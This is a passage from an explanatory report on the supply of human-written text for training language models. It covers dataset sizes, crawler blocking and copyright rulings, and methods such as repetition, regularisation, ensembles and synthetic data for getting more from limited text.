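The token counts also overstate how much human writing went into these models. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's shared pretraining corpus came from other models, which leaves around 12 trillion. A count can also include repeated passes over the same text, and it depends on how the tokenizer splits text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers its developers tested.

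Many of the leading closed models have no published token count. OpenAI did not publish the dataset size for GPT-4, nor Google for Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. When Nature published its feature, OpenAI had not disclosed the size of o1 or its dataset. Inferring dataset size from compute requires assuming a ratio of tokens to parameters, which is what an outsider would want to check. If a company had trained on 100 trillion tokens in 2026, the public record might not show it.

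### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the recent large models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller subnetworks, called experts, and route each token to a few of them. An ordinary dense model uses every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, which keeps the computation per token low.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, and it is unclear which parameters to count in a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 670 training tokens per active parameter, which would be 34 times the compute-optimal ratio. Counting all its parameters gives 21 tokens each, almost exactly compute-optimal. The right count is probably somewhere in between, since experts that are inactive for one token still store knowledge the model uses for others.

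K2-Horizon's developers trained a dense 32B model and a 36B mixture-of-experts model on the same 22 trillion tokens. The 36B model nearly matched the dense one with a seventh of the active parameters, and so about a seventh of the compute, but it used just as much text. It also had a new attention design, so its performance may not be due entirely to the mixture-of-experts design.

A developer with a fixed compute budget can use that saving to train on more text. Suppose each active parameter is equivalent to seven parameters in a dense model. By the loss formula, the best ratio then rises from 20 to roughly 140 tokens per active parameter, and the best dataset grows by √7, or 2.6 times. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 108 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion. The factor of seven comes from one pair of fairly small models, so this is only an illustration. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025),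 a set of notes on that model, reports that Kimi K2's developers found that adding experts at fixed compute consistently lowered the loss, which gives some support for the direction of the effect.

Better designs can also reduce the need for text. *EMO* (2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model trained on 1 trillion tokens consistently outperformed OLMoE, an older one trained on 5 trillion tokens from the same corpus. The paper credits changes such as an expert shared by all tokens. Size may also have helped, since the newer model has 14 billion parameters in total and OLMoE has about 7 billion. Gains like this would delay the exhaustion of text, while lower training costs per token hasten it. The 2024 projections account for neither effect.

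### Claims that the text has already run out

Several prominent people have suggested that developers reached the limit years before 2028. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a December 2024 conference talk that the field had reached "peak data", because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. In January 2025 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said that AI companies had exhausted the sum of human knowledge for training in 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI researchers who worked on GPT-4.5 said its pretraining was limited more by data than by compute, unlike that of earlier models.

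Published figures don't support Musk's claim, taken literally, that developers have used all the text. Nature's feature from a month earlier also described the internet as nearly used up, but it put training sets at tens of trillions of tokens. Even 36 trillion tokens is only about an eighth of the effective stock.

It is more plausible that developers have used up the best text. By 2024 Meta had already trained Llama 3 on four times as much text as the strictly filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline contains. Developers now look for useful text in material they would once have discarded. For GLM-5, Z.ai and Tsinghua University trained a classifier to find pages with rare knowledge in medium- to low-quality web text. They also collected code again from the major hosting sites, which gave them 28% more distinct tokens than they had for the previous model.

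The 2022 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues fits this reading. They predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, though Fortune (2024) gives their date as 2026. The forecast was roughly right about demand, since training sets passed 10 trillion tokens in 2024. Its main error was about how much other text developers could use.

Sutskever's argument is mainly about growth rates, and he was right about them. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web grows by at most 10% a year, while training compute grows about fivefold. This gap existed long before 2024, but it did no harm while the stock of text was much larger than any training dataset. It limits a developer only when the developer's demand for text, which grows about 2.2-fold a year, gets close to the amount it can collect.

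OpenAI may have run out of the kinds of text it most wanted when it trained GPT-4.5. A company can have too little data for its compute even when most of the web is unused, because the remaining text improves a model less per token. Without knowing the size of the training dataset, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had run short of all usable text or only of the best.

The opposing view in 2025 was that pretraining text would not become a constraint until after 2026. On this view, pretraining had seemed to stall in 2024 because companies had released few models with much more pretraining compute than GPT-4, not because they lacked text. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with that. The largest known training run grew from 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to only 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra that December. Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, but it came out in mid-2025.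 Compute-optimal training at those three scales needs 8, 13 and 41 trillion tokens, all well below the estimated stock of text. Heavy overtraining would raise these numbers severalfold, though, so the case for this view is weaker for the best text than for text in general.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index warns that real-world training data could run out within six years, according to AllMind's *AI May Be Running Out Of Data, Stanford Report Warns*. That would be by 2032, the end of the interval that Villalobos and colleagues gave, so this may be the same forecast rather than new evidence.

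Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited data is already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. According to the essay, progress in 2025 would have been faster with more high-quality internet text, but reinforcement learning and other new methods kept up the overall pace. The essay does not measure the loss. Its argument is compatible with the full stock of text being used up in 2028, since the returns from extra text can fall for years before a developer has used all of it.

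## Legal and technical limits on collecting text

Website owners can block crawlers, and copyright holders can sue a developer that has already copied their work. Forecasts of when text will run out ignore these limits and treat every page on the public web as available for training. So far the limits have closed off only a small part of the web's text, though they mainly affect news sites and other well-maintained sources.

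### How owners keep crawlers out

A robots.txt file lists the crawlers that an owner wants to keep off all or part of a website. For example, an owner can disallow GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and still admit Googlebot, which indexes pages for Google's search engine. The file cannot stop a crawler whose operator ignores it. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, documented the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared crawlers on sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. A study cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) found that crawlers obey robots.txt less often when its rules are strict.

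Website owners also sometimes block the wrong crawler names. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5% of websites disallowed names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but did not disallow its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. The paper describes robots.txt as legally unenforceable, although *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that it is enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research.

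A server can also refuse to send pages to a crawler. This works even if the crawler's operator ignores robots.txt, but it fails when the crawler passes for an ordinary visitor. Few site owners had set up such blocking themselves, so Cloudflare's default settings matter. The company serves nearly 20% of the internet, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) explains that since 15 September 2026, sites that newly join Cloudflare block training crawlers by default on pages with ads but still allow search crawlers.

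Many crawlers collect pages for both search and training. Cloudflare attributes 51.8% of crawling to training, 36.6% to mixed uses and 8.6% to search. In July, Cloudflare planned to block mixed crawlers, including Googlebot, wherever an owner refused training, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026). Those sites could have lost their place in search results. On the day the new defaults took effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets owners refuse training and stay in search. This presumably depends on each company keeping pages it crawls for search out of its training data.

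Paywalls limit the full text to subscribers, but subscribers can still copy it, and some sites let visitors read a few articles free. Longpre and colleagues found paywalls on about a quarter of the largest sources of training text, compared with 1.6% of randomly chosen domains. Domains with paywalls supplied 4% to 11% of the tokens in the datasets they studied, so crawlers had evidently reached a good deal of that text.

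Terms of service are written in ordinary language, so they can forbid crawling, AI training or commercial use with more nuance than robots.txt allows. They don't technically block crawlers, and most crawlers disregard them, so they are useful to a site's owner mainly as grounds for a lawsuit.

### How much text owners have closed

Longpre and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative audited about 14,000 web domains used in three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They combined the 2,000 domains that contribute the most tokens to each dataset (3,950 after removing duplicates) with 10,000 chosen at random from the 10 million domains that appear in all three. They used archived copies to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one AI-related crawler from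 the whole site.

| Tokens restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the three datasets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Tokens from the largest domains | under 3% | 20–33% |
| Tokens from news sites among the largest domains | 3% | nearly 45% |

Terms of service restricted far more text, about 45% of the tokens in C4, though the 95% interval runs from roughly 28% to 58%.

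The robots.txt figures overstate the loss to most individual developers. Among C4's largest domains, site owners had barred at least one crawler from 28% of tokens. They had barred OpenAI from 25.9%, but Anthropic and Common Crawl from 13.3% each, and Meta from 4.1%.

If these losses applied to the whole stock of text, they would change the forecasts only slightly. With demand growing 2.2-fold a year, losing 7% of the stock would bring forward the date when it is fully used by about a month, and losing 45% would bring it forward by about nine months. The loss in quality may matter more, since about half of the largest domains are news sites or periodicals, and the text that remains open comes disproportionately from the websites of organisations and shops.

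More recent studies count websites instead of tokens, so they can't directly test Longpre and colleagues' forecast that another 2% to 4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of websites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, while 4.0% disallowed Googlebot. The share that disallowed GPTBot had risen since the summer of 2023, but the share for Googlebot had stayed flat. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and found that the reputable ones restricted AI crawlers much more and that the gap was growing. A developer that obeys robots.txt may therefore collect news with a higher share of misinformation than one that ignores it.

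Cloudflare's new default could add to the closures. Domains with ads supplied 24% to 45% of tokens in the three datasets. If Cloudflare serves a fifth of these domains and all of its share used the setting, it would cover at most 5% to 9% of tokens, including some that owners had already closed. The immediate effect should be much smaller because the default applies to new domains.

### Copyright in the United States

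Copyright law determines whether a developer may train on text it has copied. In the United States, the main defence is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. They pay particular attention to whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training language models on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use, as Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) recounts. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download pirated books and keep them in a permanent library.

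In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he considered training highly transformative, and the authors had no evidence of market harm. He warned that a better-prepared case could succeed by showing that AI output dilutes the market for human writing.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Silicon Canals reports that the settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each before costs, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was fair use, so the settlement compensates for obtaining and keeping pirated copies.

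The first appeals court ruling reached the opposite result, but for a different kind of AI. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material built from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. ROSS's tool competed directly with Westlaw, and the company could have used freely available court opinions instead (National Law Review, *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*). The court expressly distinguished the tool from generative AI because it returned existing passages rather than writing new text.

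The judges counted damage to a developing market for training data as harm to Thomson Reuters, and this reasoning could still matter for language models. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost licence fees. Chhabria considered it circular to count them, because a developer owes no fee for a use that is fair. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that the decisions can be reconciled if licensing evidence counts only when a court finds that the training was not transformative.

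A larger test is pending in New York, where news publishers including the *New York Times* are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The US Justice Department has backed the two companies, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The publishers claim rights to 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The money at stake could be large, but if the average work is about 1,000 tokens long, the works total 11 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Llama 3's training set.

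### The European Union and India

EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Developers may use the exception if they have lawful access to the text and the copyright holder has not opted out by reserving its rights. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he considered that the exception generally covers training a language model when those conditions are met. A chatbot that retrieves an article and recognisably reuses its wording could still infringe the publisher's rights.

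The opinion does not bind the court, and Szpunar advised it not to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) argues that his reasoning supports opt-outs written in ordinary language in a website's terms. If the court agrees, owners could exclude far more text than they now do through robots.txt.

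In India, the Delhi High Court denied the news agency ANI a preliminary injunction against OpenAI on 24 July 2026. Judge Amit Bansal read an exception for private use, "including research", broadly enough to cover training, according to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*. He required the copies to come from lawful sources, which excludes pirate libraries and paywalled sites accessed without permission. The ruling is provisional, and Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) notes that the main case is still pending.

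### What existing text costs

Licensing deals are weak evidence of the price of a token. Google has reportedly agreed to pay 400 publications for content used in AI, but a Russian news item that mentions the agreement, Sostav's *Суд проверит использование новостного контента в ответах Google Gemini*, gives no price. Even a known total can be hard to interpret because, as Baker Botts notes, a bundled deal may not reflect a price for training.

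The Anthropic settlement pays $3,000 a book, though as compensation for infringement and not as a licence fee. An 80,000-word book has about 100,000 tokens, so this is $30,000 per million tokens. At that length, all the books in the settlement would contain about 48 billion tokens, roughly 0.3% of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3.

Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. The table compares the settlement with an assumed purchase price of $20 a copy, and with the price at which 15 trillion tokens would cost $500 million.

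| | Price per book | Price per million tokens | Cost of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | $3,000 | $30,000 | $450 billion |
| Buying a copy, before scanning | $20 | $200 | $3 billion |
| Equal to OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 | $3.33 | $33 | $500 million |

At the settlement price, $500 million would pay for about 170,000 books. No developer could assemble a whole pretraining dataset at that price, and paying it would make sense only for text far more useful than average. Under Alsup's ruling, however, a developer that has bought a book can train on it without a licence. Buying one copy of every book in the settlement at $20 each would have cost about $10 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic agreed to pay.

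That cheaper option depends on courts continuing to treat training as fair use. If they applied the Third Circuit's view of licensing to language models, developers would need the copyright owner's permission as well as a copy, and the owner could refuse or charge much more than the retail price.

### Who bears the cost

Legal and technical limits have so far raised the price of the best text more than they have reduced the total quantity. They also favour developers who collected text early. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and the crawls behind RefinedWeb and Dolma ended in February and June 2023, before most of the restrictions. Newcomers can still download these datasets, which limits their disadvantage, but they can't easily recreate the larger private crawls that established companies may have made, or collect what sites have published since closing to crawlers.

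Companies with search engines have a further advantage. Across C4's largest domains, owners had blocked Google's search crawler from 1.0% of tokens and OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9%. Google can therefore reach pages that many competitors can't, although it still couldn't rely on the EU exception to train on pages whose owners had validly opted out.

Developers that collected text early can still be sued over it. Anthropic's settlement concerned books it had already downloaded, and a ruling against OpenAI in New York would concern articles it has already copied. Such a ruling could turn a large archive of old text from an advantage into a liability, especially for a company that can't show how it obtained each copy.

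## Getting more from the same text

A developer that can't collect more text can repeat what it has, train a larger model on it, or change the training method so the model learns more from each pass. All three work in experiments, but the gains shrink as compute grows, and most experiments used less than a thousandth of the text in a leading model's dataset.

### Repeated passes over the data

Before 2023, most developers of large language models made a single pass over their data, and some researchers advised against reusing text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how repetition affects performance. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and the longest runs processed 900 billion tokens. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens.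 Its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made one pass over 178 billion tokens.

The researchers then worked out how much fresh text the repeated text is worth. They assumed that each repetition keeps a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the value of the one before. With U distinct tokens and R repetitions after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

D′ = U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^R].

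If δ is small, this sum is close to

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)), where R\* = (1 − δ)/δ.

The decay constant R\* determines how quickly repetition loses its value. A fit to 182 of the runs gave an R\* of 15.39, so each repetition is worth about 6% less than the previous one. Repetition can't raise the effective amount of text above 1 + R\*, or 16.4, times the distinct text. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, a new repetition loses half its value after about 11 repetitions and 63% after 15, although they describe R\* as roughly a half-life.

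*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to models trained on up to 2.6 billion distinct tokens for up to 16 passes, and found a much lower R\* of 4.4 for ordinary models. The table shows what both values imply.

| Passes over the data | Worth in fresh text, R\* = 15.4 | Value of the last pass, R\* = 15.4 | Worth in fresh text, R\* = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the dataset | 85% of a fresh pass | 3.2 times |
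| 16 | 10.6 times | 39% | 5.3 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times | 8% | 5.4 times |
| No limit | 16.4 times | 0% | 5.4 times |

Going from 16 passes to 40 takes two and a half times the compute and, even with the higher constant, adds only 43% to the effective data. The true result at 40 passes is probably worse, because the formula doesn't allow for extra passes doing harm, and in some runs they raised the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues removed such runs from the fit where they could identify them, and the formula clearly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 passes.

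The estimate of R\* also depends on a similar constant in the formula, for parameters beyond what the text can support. When the researchers left that part out, R\* fell from 15.4 to 2.9, but the share of variation the formula explained fell only from 78% to 74%, so the data do not determine R\* precisely. This hardly matters at four passes, where the three values of R\* make the text worth 2.9 to 3.7 times its size. At 40 passes, they make it worth 3.9 to 15.2 times its size.

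Villalobos and colleagues had already counted some repetition in their estimate of the usable stock, with a midpoint multiplier of 3.2. Sixteen passes would raise the multiplier to 10.6 or 5.3, depending on the constant. With demand for text growing 2.2-fold a year, the higher multiplier would postpone full use of the stock by about a year and a half, and the lower one by about eight months.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried replacing missing prose with computer code. A model with 4.2 billion parameters did as well on language tasks when Python code made up half of its 84 billion training tokens. They suggested doubling a dataset with code and then making four passes, for eight times the original number of tokens. This can't work for the largest datasets because there are only about 0.8 trillion tokens of public code.

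### Larger models on the same text

Undertraining means using a larger model and less data than is compute-optimal. Villalobos and colleagues used the corrected loss formula to estimate how much a developer already using all 300 trillion tokens of the effective stock could gain by adding parameters. A compute-optimal model for that much text has 15 trillion parameters and takes 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP to train. Its finite size adds 0.0126 to the loss, and the finite data adds 0.0106. Making the model larger can remove nearly all of the loss due to size, but it doesn't reduce the loss due to data.

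| Increase in parameters and compute, text fixed | Increase in compute that would give the same loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 times |
| 100 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 46 times |
| No limit | 83 times |

The last row shows the plateau, where the gain is equivalent to nearly two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that getting near it would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute, and they expected progress to continue at a falling rate for three to six years.

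The result of this toy calculation depends heavily on how much an oversized model can learn from limited text. In the fit by Muennighoff and colleagues, extra parameters lost their value so quickly that no model could be worth more than 6.3 times the compute-optimal size. With that cap, the plateau in the table would be worth only about 5 times the compute, instead of 83 times.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) traced the rapid decay in the value of extra parameters to poorly fitting coefficients in the loss formula. Muennighoff's team had taken these coefficients from another group's runs, and they explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass results. Refitting them to those results raised this to 99% and nearly eliminated the decay. The constant of 15.4 for repeated text also came from the original coefficients,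 which is another reason to treat it as approximate.

Lovelace and colleagues found a different cost, overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens as fresh and then adds a penalty:

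L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

P is a fitted constant. The penalty is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of repetitions and the number of parameters per distinct token. In a more detailed version, it grows more than proportionally with both. The 300 trillion tokens in the toy calculation include about three passes over the data, so the penalty would apply and would increase as the developer enlarged the model.

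Muennighoff's team recommended putting most extra compute into more passes over the data, but Lovelace and colleagues, based on their law, recommend larger models and fewer passes. They tested this by training one model according to each rule, with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and comparing perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Rule followed | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
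|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

### Regularisation, ensembles and distillation

Developers can reduce overfitting by changing how they train models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the usual training settings, both extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually made the models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes for each.

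Their first remedy was regularisation, which discourages memorising. They used a form called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps reinforcing it. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for their two largest models was 3.2. With weight decay tuned for each size, larger models consistently did better than smaller ones.

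They also built ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. The models in each ensemble were the same size but had different random starting points and saw the text in different orders. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the researchers estimated a single model of unlimited size would. One theory is that each model happens to learn only some of the useful patterns in the text, so the group covers more of them.

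Kim and colleagues measure these gains by how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. Their standard method already makes repeated passes over the text, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Basis | Text the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| One regularised model, 1.4 billion parameters | Trained | 2.09 times as much |
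| One regularised model of unlimited size | Extrapolated | 2.29 times |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | Trained | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | Extrapolated | 5.17 times |

The paper's headline figure is 5.17, but 3.75 is better supported. The higher figure comes from extrapolating from at most five models of four sizes, first to an unlimited number of models and then to unlimited size.

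If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the paper's rule for ensembles implies, together they would use about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 11,000 times the compute-optimal amount for 200 million tokens.

An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Distillation reduces this compute by training a smaller student model on text that the ensemble generates, mixed with the original text. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models of 300 million parameters into one model of the same size as each member, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even distilling a single 300-million-parameter model into a new model of the same size produced a better model than the original. The developer still needs compute to train the original models.

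### Diffusion models and sparse models

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) claims that diffusion language models gain more from repeated text than ordinary, or autoregressive, models do. Another team made a similar claim that year. An autoregressive model learns to predict text from left to right. The diffusion models in the paper learn to fill in tokens hidden at random, using the words on both sides. Each pass through the text hides different tokens, so a repeated passage gives the model a new problem.

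Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, argue that these comparisons used badly regularised ordinary models. They trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 257 million parameters, on 100 million distinct tokens. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, they reproduced diffusion's advantage, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper limit on the model's true loss, so the small remaining difference doesn't show that diffusion is worse. Results were similar for models with 140 million and 664 million parameters. Most of diffusion's reported advantage therefore seems to come from poor regularisation of the ordinary models.

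Hiding tokens helps a little by itself. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token both in the original text and in a copy with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this improved the models about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text would. The models had up to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 million distinct tokens. The method requires a second calculation for each batch of text. They also report a gain of 10 percentage points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but this means little because the baseline model scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

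Sparse training sets many of a model's connections to zero. In the version that Wu and colleagues studied, the training program regularly removes the weakest connections and adds new ones at random, so training on repeated text doesn't always adjust the same connections. In mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, the connections inside each expert stay in place.

With half the connections set to zero, R\* rose from 4.4 to about 6.9, so 16 passes over a text were worth one pass over 7.1 times as much text, instead of 5.3 times. Wu and colleagues fitted the formula behind this result to 500 runs, with models equivalent to dense ones of up to 1.92 billion parameters, and checked it on models up to four times larger. They also report that sparse models can match the best dense ones with an eighth to a tenth of the compute. That figure excludes operations on connections set to zero, which current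 systems often can't skip efficiently, so the saving in practice would be smaller and could disappear.

### From billions of tokens to trillions

Apart from Muennighoff's, these experiments used at most 6 billion distinct tokens, about 2,500 times fewer than Llama 3 was trained on. Some evidence suggests that the gains persist as datasets grow. Kim and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the advantage of their best method stayed at about five times. The fitted curves for their methods fall at nearly the same rate, which would make the advantage constant at any scale.

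That extrapolation is fragile, however. The curves level off at losses between 1.89 and 1.96, and at 15 trillion tokens the standard method's curve would be only about 0.13 above its final level. A difference of 0.07 between the final levels is well within the uncertainty of such a fit, and at that scale it could greatly increase the advantage or eliminate it.

Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70% but made single-pass training worse. With 250 million distinct tokens, it helped only above about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, some 170 times the compute-optimal amount. With 500 million tokens, the threshold was about 130 times the compute-optimal amount. If a similar ratio holds for 15 trillion tokens, strong weight decay would start to help at about 10^28 FLOP, or 20 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

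Leading developers today train models with far fewer parameters per token than the models in these experiments. Kim and colleagues' largest model had 7 parameters for every distinct token, while Llama 3-70B had about 0.005. Under the simplest law of Lovelace and colleagues, each repetition would cause about 1,500 times less overfitting in Llama 3-70B. A leading developer can probably make several passes over its text with ordinary settings, and would need the more elaborate methods only if its compute grew much faster than its text.

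The ensemble would take much longer to become feasible. It uses 11,000 times the compute-optimal amount, so training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^29 FLOP, around 1,500 times as much as Grok 4. Even if the full 5.17-fold advantage held at that scale, it would cover only about two years of growth in demand for text.

Repeating text a few times is the best-supported method at larger scale. Muennighoff's four-pass comparison used 44 billion distinct tokens, and Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, kept improving through 4.25 passes over its data. But nobody trained a matching model on fresh text, so Galactica's results don't show how much repetition helped compared with new text.

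### Algorithmic progress and data efficiency

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same performance. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate of a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.3 to 6.3). They say some of this comes from using data more efficiently, but they don't know how much. They think data efficiency may be improving fast enough to compensate for running out of new text.

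Under the 6ND rule, a developer can save compute by using fewer parameters, fewer tokens or both. If the whole saving came from tokens, the text needed for a given performance would fall 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than demand grows. If the saving were split equally, the text needed would fall only 1.6-fold a year, and the shortfall would grow by about 40% a year. At the central estimate, token savings would have to account for about 86% of measured progress for a fixed stock of text to keep up with demand.

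Better data can also look like algorithmic progress. A model trained on well-filtered text may reach a given score with less compute even if the training method hasn't changed. That gain comes from choosing the best part of the existing stock, so it can't be repeated indefinitely. Villalobos and colleagues expect little gain from further selection. They cite one study in which selection helped less than tripling the dataset, and another in which it helped about as much as adding 20% more text.

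An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a model can gain from better data and how much from better use of data. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text and averaged its scores on three tests.

| Training on mathematical text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
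| 4 billion tokens, ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The new text added about 6 points, and better use of it added another 10. The paper describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That overstates the benefit, because the run on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the score by 4 points, and they might also have helped with 73 billion.

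The usual measure of algorithmic progress would miss much of this gain, or even count it as a loss, because an ensemble of eight models takes eight times the compute of one. So past progress in saving compute is a poor guide to how fast developers can learn to use less text. They had little reason to try while text was plentiful, and the weight decay results suggest they left some easy improvements unused. But if much of the measured progress came from better filtering, it will slow as the best text runs out, and extra compute won't make up for that.

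## Text written by models

A developer that is short of human text can train on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten. Producing it requires chip time instead of licence fees, so a shortage of text could become a demand for compute. This only works if models keep improving when they train on synthetic data.

### Three methods

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where new information could come from |
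|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | An existing document and an instruction | The same content in another form | The rewriting model's own knowledge, including its mistakes |
| Generating new documents | A topic, keywords or a few facts | A new article, story or textbook chapter | Whatever the generating model learned in training |
| Distillation | Prompts or text given to a stronger model | The stronger model's answers, or its probabilities for each next token | The stronger model's training data and compute |

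Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, give an example of rephrasing. A sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, becomes a question about where the method came from, followed by the answer. The new version adds no facts, but a model trained on both versions gets practice at recalling the same fact in different ways.

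In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) drew keywords at random from Common Crawl and had a 7-billion-parameter model write new textbook chapters about them.

Rephrasing is partly distillation if the rewriting model was trained on far more text than the new model will be. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distill, so it can't use that part of the benefit to make up for scarce data.

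### Model collapse

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 documents, one of which mentions a rare disease. The model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the disease. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If none does and the next model trains only on the new documents, neither it nor any later model can learn about the disease. The table gives the approximate chance that a topic has disappeared after several generations.

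| Documents mentioning the topic at the start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

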